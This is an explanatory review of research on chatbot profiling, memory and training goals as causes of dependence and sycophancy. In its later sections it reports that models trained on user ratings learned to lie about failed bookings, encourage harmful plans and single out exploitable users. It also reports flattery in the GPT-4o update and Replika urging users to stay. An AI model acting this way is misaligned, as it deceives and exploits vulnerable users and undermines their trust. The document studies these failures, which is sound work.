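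Montag and colleagues ask why companies that use AI to predict what will hold people's interest could not also use it to spot problematic use and help people cut down. The chatbot might suggest doing something else after a while, though they doubt this would be enough. They also see a reason for pessimism in online gambling, where sites typically offer only basic help, such as spending limits and helplines, even though the problem is recognised and researchers have shown that stronger measures work. If a record is detailed enough to show that someone is struggling, an advertiser could also use it to see when that person is vulnerable.

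### What sceptics should expect to find

If a trial gave only some people's chatbots a profile, sceptics should expect those people to get better answers and find it no harder than the others to stop using them. They might even spend less time chatting. Tailored arguments should change about as many minds as generic ones, and telling people how the chatbot had used their profile should make little difference.

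Questionnaires that require lasting impairment should identify far fewer people than the present ones. People who score high on the present ones should often be those whose work or studies benefit from a chatbot. If researchers took the chatbot away for a month, most of these people would probably be annoyed, find another way to do the task and feel no urge to chat when idle. Heavy use for comfort should usually fade when the loneliness or depression behind it lifts, without treatment for the chatbot use itself.

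The sceptics' position would be weaker if long-term studies found many people who wanted to cut down, repeatedly failed, and lost sleep, jobs or friends as a result, with no earlier disorder to explain it. If this happened more often to people whose chatbots profiled them, the critics of profiling would have the evidence they need. Sceptics who call the labels premature also need to say in advance what evidence would change their minds, since otherwise they could dismiss any finding as too early. For addiction, Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues have named the four kinds of evidence they want. For manipulation, sceptics would first have to say which uses of personal knowledge they would condemn in a teacher.

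## The case that training goals matter more than the profile

The teacher in the sceptics' example used her pupil's fear of algebra to help, but a private tutor could use the same fear to keep the parents paying for lessons. People who hold the third position think a chatbot can likewise use its knowledge of a user to help or exploit them, depending on the goal for which the company designed and trained it. On this view, the critics have noticed a real danger but are wrong to blame the profile. The sceptics are right that adapting to someone is ordinary help, but only if the goal is good.

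Two older technologies suggest that a detailed profile is neither necessary for people to become attached to software nor enough to make them attached. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. Its creator's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The software that recommends posts on social media has far more information about people, but most users feel no close bond with it. Nobody had trained ELIZA to win approval either, so the example weakens the case against profiles but doesn't show that training goals are to blame.

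### Social reward hacking

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Developers usually specify a goal and then use feedback to judge how well the system meets it. Kirk and colleagues object that this treats a person's wishes as fixed, whereas a chatbot that someone talks to for months can change both what they want and how they judge its answers. For example, a writer who began by asking for blunt criticism may grow used to praise and start to give honest answers low ratings. Judged by those ratings, a chatbot that praised the writer would appear to be doing well. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning an AI system with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

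The failure they fear most is a form of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. In *social* reward hacking, a chatbot uses social cues, such as warmth or flattery, to shape what a user wants and believes in ways that earn a short-term reward but harm the user's long-term wellbeing. The reward might be a longer conversation, more personal disclosure or a higher rating.

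Sycophancy is one example, and emotional pressure to stay is another. The paper cites a report that Replika's companion chatbots had urged users not to delete the app. Nobody has to plan such behaviour, because training strengthens whatever scored well. The paper suggests that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the AI system nor the user intends it, since people guard more readily against deliberate deception than against unintended effects.

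The paper does give personalisation a role. People tend to see an interaction as a relationship when each side affects the other, neither is easy to replace, and each conversation builds on earlier ones. A chatbot that remembers its user can strengthen all three impressions. The paper therefore supports the claim that training goals matter, but it does not rank them above the profile.

### One lonely user and two chatbots

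Suppose two chatbots have the same profile of a man called Tomas. He moved to a new city in the spring and lives alone. He feels worst late in the evening, has been skipping a choir he used to enjoy, and warms to people who take his side.

Both chatbots started from the same language model, but their developers trained them differently. One developer trained the "ratings chatbot" by rewarding answers that users rated highly the same day. The other trained the "outcomes chatbot" by rewarding answers that left users better off three months later, as measured by a questionnaire about loneliness. The training covered many users with profiles like Tomas's, so before he types anything, each chatbot already tends to answer people like him in a certain way.

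One Thursday, Tomas tells the chatbot that he is too tired for choir practice. A comforting reply would tell him he deserves a quiet night and offer to keep him company. An encouraging reply would sympathise, remind him that he came home happy last time and suggest going for the first half. The figures below are invented averages for people like him.

| | Comforting reply | Encouraging reply |
|---|---|---|
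| Rating that evening, out of 5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Fall in loneliness after three months, on a 100-point scale | 1 | 6 |

Training on the top row makes the comforting reply more likely, and training on the bottom row favours the encouraging one. The training goal sets the direction of the chatbot's influence, and the profile makes that influence stronger. If both developers deleted the profile, the ratings chatbot would still offer comfort and the outcomes chatbot would still suggest going. But the ratings chatbot could not use the fact that Tomas warms to people who take his side, and the outcomes chatbot could not remind him that he came home happy last time.

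Critics of profiling can accept all of this and still object to the profile. If the training goal is bad, a detailed profile makes the harm worse, so the profile is still part of the cause.

The outcomes chatbot is not automatically safe either. If Tomas reports his own loneliness, a chatbot could improve his score by persuading him to expect less from friendship, which would be a delayed form of social reward hacking. Training might also lead the chatbot to use guilt, if guilt gets people to choir practice more reliably than encouragement does. Tomas would end up less lonely, but many people would still say the chatbot had manipulated him. Training for long-term welfare therefore addresses the charge of addiction better than the charge of manipulation.

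### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

Both companies describe goals closer to those of the outcomes chatbot. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives more weight to whether people leave having done what they came for than to clicks or time spent, and says that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". OpenAI also introduced break reminders during long sessions and said that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave a boyfriend, without giving an answer. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable and that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise emotional dependency.

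In October 2025, OpenAI began treating emotional reliance on AI as a safety risk. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians helped it define when attachment is unhealthy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut the number of answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. That figure does not show whether users became less dependent.

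OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI published in March, describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The company revised the Spec on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version rests on five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also adds guidance on how memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants.

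In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases. Deciding whether to comfort Tomas or encourage him is a hard case.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. They consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it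 while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

A company's stated aims are not evidence that it has achieved them, and both companies acknowledge that their models can fall short. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and no training can cover every situation. A model may also produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI similarly attributes the model's behaviour to both deliberate decisions and their unintended effects. Researchers would need to follow users for months to find out whether either company has achieved its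 aims.

### Whether commercial pressure makes the distinction idle

Critics of profiling doubt that a company will keep a good goal when a worse one makes more money. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful, and it hopes that people it helps will subscribe. But this measure doesn't distinguish people who return every day because the chatbot is useful from people who cannot stop. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes ChatGPT as "a tool people rely on every day", and the company benefits from that reliance whatever the reason for it. Anthropic has commercial pressures too, since its constitution calls Claude central to the company's commercial success and that success central to its mission.

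The pressure may be greater for companion chatbots. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* argues that subscriptions, limits on memory and changes to the model can turn a teenager's emotional attachment into economic dependence. If a chatbot kept long-term memories only for paying users, for instance, a user who cancelled would lose a companion that knew them. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* finds Jang's essay too detached and says companies should ideally already have ways to detect dependency.

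Supporters of the third position can reply that this objection proves their point, because money causes harm by changing the training goal. I think they are right about the cause, but their reply does little to protect users.

 A user can delete a profile but cannot inspect or change what the company trained the model to do.

A small study shows how hard it can be for users to see a chatbot's goal. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot that had a goal for each conversation. The participants did not know about the goals at first. When the researchers revealed them, along with the profiles Day had built, some participants felt empowered and others disenchanted. Because goals can be hard to see, restricting the profile may be the more practical safeguard, even if the goal does more harm.

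### Who decides what is good for the user

Sceptics worry that training a chatbot towards a goal such as long-term welfare lets a company decide how people ought to live, whereas a rating, though crude, records the user's own judgement. Tomas might be recovering from an illness and for now prefer a quiet chat to singing. A chatbot that kept sending him to choir practice would then be a nuisance, even if it had been trained to promote his welfare.

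Kirk and colleagues recognise the conflict between what people want now and what helps them later. They suggest that a chatbot could sometimes make its help harder to get so that people keep their skills, and could use evidence and sound argument to help people who want to change their habits. Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection is also meant to limit paternalism, and its constitution warns against moralising. But the chatbot still has to guess what the person would endorse. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes the constitution's ethics as distinctly Western, with the self-governing individual at the centre.

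Welfare is also hard to measure. Over three months Tomas might exchange a thousand messages with the chatbot, change jobs and meet someone, and a developer could not easily tell which reply had helped. A rating is immediate and tied to one conversation, so it is much easier to train on. Developers could instead ask people at the start what they want from the chatbot and judge it by their answers. However, people are entitled to change their minds, and Kirk and colleagues concede that legitimate changes of preference are difficult to tell from undue influence.

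### A trial that varies both the goal and the profile

The clearest test would be to randomly assign people to the ratings chatbot or the outcomes chatbot, each with or without a profile. If the third position is right, the choice of goal should affect dependence and wellbeing more than the profile does. The profile should also make users of the ratings chatbot worse off and users of the outcomes chatbot better off. These effects could cancel out in an average across all users, so researchers would have to measure the profile's effect separately for each goal.

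The position would be hard to defend if the profile also made people dependent on the chatbot trained for outcomes, or if users of all four chatbots fared equally well after several months.

On this view, we should also expect immediate approval of a chatbot to diverge from its later benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) offers some support, finding that early ratings overstated how much people would like relationship-seeking chatbots after a month.

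Outside the laboratory, dependence should rise much more when a company starts rewarding longer chats without changing its memory feature than when it adds memory without changing its training goals. But companies rarely make such changes one at a time. OpenAI added both advertisements and a new memory system to ChatGPT in 2026, so a rise in dependence that year could have come from either.

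## How a chatbot infers what its user is like and changes its answers

All three positions assume that a chatbot can work out what someone is like and change its answers accordingly. Researchers have tested this by looking inside language models for a representation of the user, and by adding a user profile to the input and comparing the answers.

### Finding a user model

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, each list contains 5,120 numbers. The list at a given point in the text, written h, is the model's internal state at that point. If the model tracks the user's age, h should contain information about it.

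A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts an attribute from h. It gives each possible category a probability:

softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights for each category. Multiplying a row by h and adding the matching number from b gives that category's score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If "adult", "adolescent" and "child" score 2, 1 and 0, the results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Researchers set W and b by training the probe on conversations where they already know the user's age, without changing the language model.

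In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status this way. They used a separate yes-or-no probe for each category, which works on the same principle. Because they had no suitable real chats with labelled users, they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to role-play 13,900 conversations. They added a sentence to the end of each one beginning "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and read h at its last word. On conversations held out of training, their best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. They then built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows these estimates beside the chat and lets the user change them.

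Those accuracy figures cannot establish that the model has a user model, though they do not rule one out. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the same conversations using only short runs of letters and words, without a language model. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, almost as often as the probes. Chen and colleagues had asked for conversations that reflected each attribute, so the wording often revealed the attribute. Some of the clues came from the writing style of the model that played the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90%.

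### Changing the user model

Even a perfect probe would show only that h contains the information, because the model might never use it. To test for a cause, researchers shift h in the direction that the probe associates with an attribute and check whether the answer changes:

h′ = h + Nv

Here v is the direction and N is how far to move along it. The user's words stay the same.

For each user attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question with the attribute set to opposite values, such as "male" and "female", and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its setting. When they changed the settings with a second set of probes designed for that purpose, GPT-4 was correct 93% to 100% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The settings could also change the information a user received, which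 is more troubling than a difference in style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

Garg's criticism does not apply to these experiments, because they measure the effect on the answer. But a hard enough push along the "low status" direction might produce a stereotyped answer even if the model made little use of that direction in normal conversation. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 follow-up study by Chen, Wu and colleagues, came closer to normal use. It found similar directions in several open models and used causal mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. The results suggest that clues about the user affect the answer through the user model.

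A model's inferences about a user may be wrong, so Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used the models' own answers as labels rather than users' true attributes. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 58,000 conversations and prompts, nearly half of them real chats. They then trained a matrix A to compress h into 128 numbers, and a matrix B to add those numbers to the internal state of a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. Training adjusted A and B until the copy's answers about the user resembled the original's as closely as possible, so the 128 numbers had to contain whatever the original had inferred about the user.

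Editing these numbers changed what Llama-3.1-8B inferred in 78% of cases. An equally large shift in the original h changed the inference in 21% of cases, and a random shift did so in 13%. The edits also flipped answers about attributes the researchers had not targeted 37% of the time. They changed responses to ordinary requests too, such as the main character of a story or a film recommendation. In the paper's main example, lowering the user's inferred income shifted travel suggestions towards cheaper options.

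Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit clues, such as a user stating their gender, scored about 0.98 on similar text, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on natural conversation. This supports Garg's suspicion of results that depend on artificial chats.

A chatbot's estimate of who its user is can change quickly when someone else starts typing. In an informal experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, someone of a different age took over partway through a conversation. Probes of the model's internal state detected the new age group almost at once if the second speaker announced the change, and usually within one or two messages otherwise. The experiment used a small set of invented conversations and probes trained on role-played ones, so its results are only suggestive. A stored profile, by contrast, is tied to the account and remains in place whoever is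 typing.

### Wrong guesses, and guesses that change nothing

Traits are harder to infer for real users than for role-played ones. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used more than 34,000 real conversations from users who had reported details such as their age, gender and education. They asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than those in the probe experiments, to guess seven attributes from a single conversation. For five of the seven, it did no better than always naming the most common category. The exceptions were gender and English proficiency.

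They also added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation, and compared the answers of three smaller models. Some differences between demographic groups were statistically significant but tiny. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Between individual conversations, however, recommendations differed by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation explained the answers better than the user's demographic group did. In one example, whether the earlier conversation was about job hunting or travel mattered more than whether the user was a man or a woman.

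A chatbot's answers can change with the conversation even if it hasn't profiled the user. For example, a discussion of luxury hotels could raise a salary recommendation simply because expensive things are already in the context. However, many of the conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied began with a set topic or prompt, and each revealed far less about the user than a year of chats would. Their study shows how little a chatbot can learn about a stranger in one conversation, but critics of profiling fear long-term use most.

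A model may also infer something correctly but barely use it. In an informal test of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, one invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another worked double shifts and struggled to heat an apartment. Gemini estimated that the first earned at least $800,000 a year and the second about $85,000. Yet it advised the first to ask for about $147,500 in a new job and the second to ask for about $145,000. Claude showed the same pattern.

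The models did adapt in matters of taste. They suggested more romances when a request for a book included emojis and exclamation marks, and more science fiction and thrillers when the request was blunt. Developers may have trained the models to use clues about class or gender freely where this would look like good service but not where it would look like discrimination, though this is a guess from a handful of prompts. If it is right, a chatbot could pass a test for biased salary advice and still adapt a great deal in conversations about relationships or hobbies.

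### How memory gets into an answer

A user model disappears when the conversation ends. A memory feature can carry information over to the next one in four steps.

Suppose Leila, who works in a hospital laboratory, tells a chatbot in March that she hates confrontation and thinks complaining to a manager always backfires. The chatbot replies that raising a problem quietly and early often prevents a bigger argument. She then asks for a recipe and mentions that she is vegetarian. In April she opens a new chat and writes, "A colleague keeps putting his name on my results. Should I tell our manager?"

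| Step | What the software does | In Leila's case |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A language model reads the March chat and writes short notes | "Dislikes confrontation and believes complaining to a manager backfires"; "Vegetarian" |
| Storage | The software saves each note with a list of numbers that represents its meaning | Two notes in Leila's profile |
| Retrieval | The software compares the April question with each note and keeps those that are similar enough | Similarity of 0.62 for the first note and 0.08 for the second, with a cut-off of 0.40 |
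| Insertion | The software places the chosen notes in the context with the question | The model receives the first note and the question |

With no memory, the chatbot might advise Leila to show her manager two clear examples. With the note, it might advise her to keep a private record and wait, since complaints tend to backfire. Extraction kept Leila's view from the March chat but dropped the chatbot's objection to it, so the April chat starts with only her side.

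Many products use a simpler design without retrieval. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the input as p = [M ‖ q], where M is all the saved memories, q is the user's question and ‖ joins the two texts. Leila's diet would then be in the context too, and the model would have to ignore it.

### Memory and agreement with the user

The main study with real users is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* by Jain, Park and colleagues (2026). For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then condensed each student's chats into a memory profile and put ten personal dilemmas to five models. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case the forum had decided that the poster had. An answer counted as sycophantic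 if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's chats | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
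| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Knowledge of the student may not explain these large increases. For Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, the profile had a much bigger effect than the full chats, even though the chats contained more information. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the details about the student. Machine-written conversations with no connection to the student also increased agreement, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. The accuracy of the model's description of the student's personality made no significant difference in the two models where the researchers could check.

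The results for politics were different. The students rated how closely explanations of ten policy issues, from abortion to trade, matched their own views. Adding their chats to the model's context made no difference on average. But when the model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale. Critics of profiling can cite this as a case where knowledge of the individual affected the answers. The study does not show whether the students' opinions then changed.

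Outside researchers cannot directly test commercial memory features, so the team built its own. A company's version might do better or worse.

### Benchmarks of memory

Other researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of test items) to find out when memory goes wrong. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIST, a benchmark of 598 questions about science, medicine and morality. Each question comes with a simulated earlier conversation in which the user expresses a misconception. MIST measures how often a model that first answered correctly switches to the user's wrong answer. The team compared each of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) with giving the model the whole earlier conversation.

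Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases with the whole conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. For GPT-5.2 the effect depended heavily on the subject:

| GPT-5.2 switching to the user's wrong answer | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Moral questions | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |

Every column draws on the same conversation, so the increase must come from how the software selects and presents what was said. The researchers trace most of it to extraction, which tends to save the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction, as in Leila's case. Making the assistant more critical of the misconception hardly lowered Mem0's rate on moral questions, which was 43.7% after a supportive assistant and 42.1% after a critical one. But if the user accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%, presumably because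 the user had now stated the change of mind.

Memory could also improve answers. When the user had been right and the model wrong, notes from Mem0 or MemOS led the model to the correct answer on about 87% of the moral questions, compared with 72% when it was given the whole conversation. The researchers reduced the harm by replacing Mem0's notes with short prose summaries that included both sides. Its rate on moral questions fell from 41% to about 13%, and its scores on a separate memory test rose slightly. Much of the problem is therefore a fixable fault in how the software takes notes, not an automatic result of remembering people.

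Memory profiles did not sway GPT-5.1's answers to the students' dilemmas, but saved notes did sway GPT-5.2's answers to the moral questions in MIST. This may be because the memories differed. Jain and colleagues' profiles described students in general and contained nothing about the dilemma, which was someone else's. In MIST, the saved note contained the mistake that the question tested. A model might handle background facts about a person well and still adopt that person's opinion when it bears directly on the question.

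*PersistBench* tests 18 models for two failures. The first is leakage, where a memory from one part of life turns up in an answer about another, as if Leila's diet affected advice about her manager. The second is sycophancy towards a user's belief stored in memory. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% of the leakage items and 59% of the sycophancy items. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% and 87.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro failed 59.5% and 100%.

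These figures help compare models, but they don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted an item as a failure if even one of three answers was bad. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between items, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which confirms that the stored details caused the leakage.

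They also showed why the problem is hard to solve by filtering. In one test, they let the model see only memories at least 60% similar to the question. Leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the rate at which the model failed to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. A chatbot with that filter would rarely flatter Leila's opinions, but it would also keep giving her chicken recipes.

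*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots for irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition (bringing up the same personal details in answers to different questions). Its 1,700 items come from long simulated relationships between 20 users and an assistant. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and memory system. The more elaborate systems tended to do worse than plain retrieval of old conversations, although one of them, MemOS, recalled facts best.

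Hu and colleagues found two reasons. The memory systems retrieved notes even when nothing in the profile was relevant, and the models then gave those notes more than twice as much weight as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Most of the models they tested were small or already old, so the size of the drop may not apply to current products. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) focuses on whether a model should use a retrieved memory to guide its answer, ignore it or update it.

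The newest models in these benchmarks include Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have successors. GPT-5.2's low leakage suggests that a newer model can do much better, but its results on moral questions show that a good model does not compensate for a poor memory system.

### Agreeing with users and keeping them talking

A chatbot can adapt to what a user thinks or to what keeps that user talking. Sycophancy towards a stored belief is the first kind of adaptation, while the fear of addiction concerns the second. If Leila believes that complaints backfire and a chatbot therefore tells her so, it has adapted to her opinion. This could make the conversation shorter, since she may get the answer she wanted and leave. If the chatbot ends every reply with a question about her sister because she has always stayed to answer such questions, it has adapted to what holds her attention,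 which it could do without agreeing with her.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, come closest to the second kind, because they study what a model assumes the user wants. They asked models to describe the likely state of mind of people seeking personal advice, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. They then trained probes to predict scores for nine such assumptions and shifted the internal state of Llama models along the directions the probes identified. Strengthening the assumption that someone wanted emotional support or validation produced more validating answers, and weakening it produced fewer. Answer quality stayed about the same for moderate shifts. The method had little effect on sycophancy about facts, and the researchers caution that the directions might reflect features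 of the language that merely accompany the assumption.

The assumption is often wrong. In one part of the study, people read messages worded to seek reassurance. They thought the writer wanted comfort or encouragement in 94% of cases when they imagined one person writing to another, but expected it in only 58% when they imagined sending the same message to an AI system. Cheng and colleagues argue that models learn from conversations between people and carry over what people want from each other. A chatbot that does this is relying on a mistaken generalization about what users want, so it needs no information about what has kept a particular person talking.

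They also had models score eight very long transcripts from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm in conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for signs that the user wanted support and company rose as the conversations went on, but Llama's fell. This suggests how a chatbot's model of its user could drift, over hundreds of messages, towards someone who wants comfort. It does not show that the drift kept the conversations going.

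These experiments show that some chatbots adapt to what users believe, particularly when a memory system has saved the belief. None of them shows a chatbot learning what keeps a particular person talking or coming back, because none measured how long people stayed or whether they returned. Training may also give chatbots a general tendency to prolong conversations. To test whether Leila's profile adds to that tendency, researchers could include a note in it that she always stays to talk about her sister, then ask for help with a spreadsheet and see whether the chatbot mentions her sister.

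## Whether training and business models reward keeping users talking

A chatbot could develop a habit of prolonging conversations without learning anything about the user. Training that rewards longer or more frequent conversations would be enough, as would a business model that earns more money from them.

### Why feedback can reward changing the user

Write s for the state a user is in when they send a message, including their mood, beliefs and habits. The chatbot gives a reply, a, and the user's feedback is a number, r(s, a), which depends on both. The reply may also change the user, so the next message comes from someone in a slightly different state:

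next s = f(s, a)

Training on single replies favours the reply with the highest r(s, a) and takes the user's state as given. Training on a series of n replies favours the highest total:

r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

A chatbot can raise its total feedback score by serving the user better at each step, or by giving an early reply that makes the user easier to please later. If users stop giving feedback when they leave, each extra message usually adds to the total, so the chatbot can also raise it by keeping them talking.

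In this example, the writer who asks for blunt criticism but grows used to praise submits one story a week for ten weeks. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| | First week | Each later week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism every week | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Praise every week | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.7 |

In the first week, training on single replies favours criticism, because criticism scores higher that day. Training on the total score favours praise from the start, because praise affects the writer in a way that raises later scores. The formula does not distinguish this effect from that of good teaching, which it would also reward, since a pupil who has learned the basics gets more out of later lessons.

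Training on single replies is not safe either. If praise had scored 0.8 in the first week, training would have favoured it immediately, whatever its effect on the writer's later work. Developers also retrain their models on new feedback, so once some writers get used to praise and rate it higher, the next round of training makes praise more likely for everyone. The chatbot can learn to flatter people even though no step of its training rewarded it for changing them.

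### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes answers labelled good more likely and those labelled bad less likely. The updated model then talked to more simulated users, whose ratings trained the next version, and the researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

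Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour had appeared or grown in all four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed, which they could not see | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk them out of the trip |
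| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The conversation in general, if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The advice setting comes closest to the formula above because the reply affects what the user does next and therefore how they rate later replies. The researchers concede this setup is unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, the model gave only one reply, so immediate approval was enough to produce the harm.

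Because most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Some had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising the other 98% appropriately. It still did so when the descriptions left out who was gullible.

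A model that answered everyone alike would have lost far more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%. This model could please both groups because it could tell them apart. The background description was a small user profile, so the result gives some support both to critics of profiling and to those who blame training. The ratings rewarded the harmful behavior, and the information about users let the model limit that behavior to the people who would rate it highly. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

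The obvious remedies did not work well. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none when only 2% of users were exploitable.

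This is evidence of what training on ratings can do in settings where the researchers expected problems. Their users were simulated, and the largest model they tested, the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, is small and old by current standards. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct, though the stakes were lower.

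Two gaps matter more for the question of dependence. First, conversations of up to ten steps produced no more harm than those of one or two, although the formula would suggest otherwise. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make the problem worse, but their results do not show this effect. Second, the reward was for approval, not time spent talking, so the experiment cannot show a model learning to keep people talking.

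### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the same failure reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the score an answer receives in training combines several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

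OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

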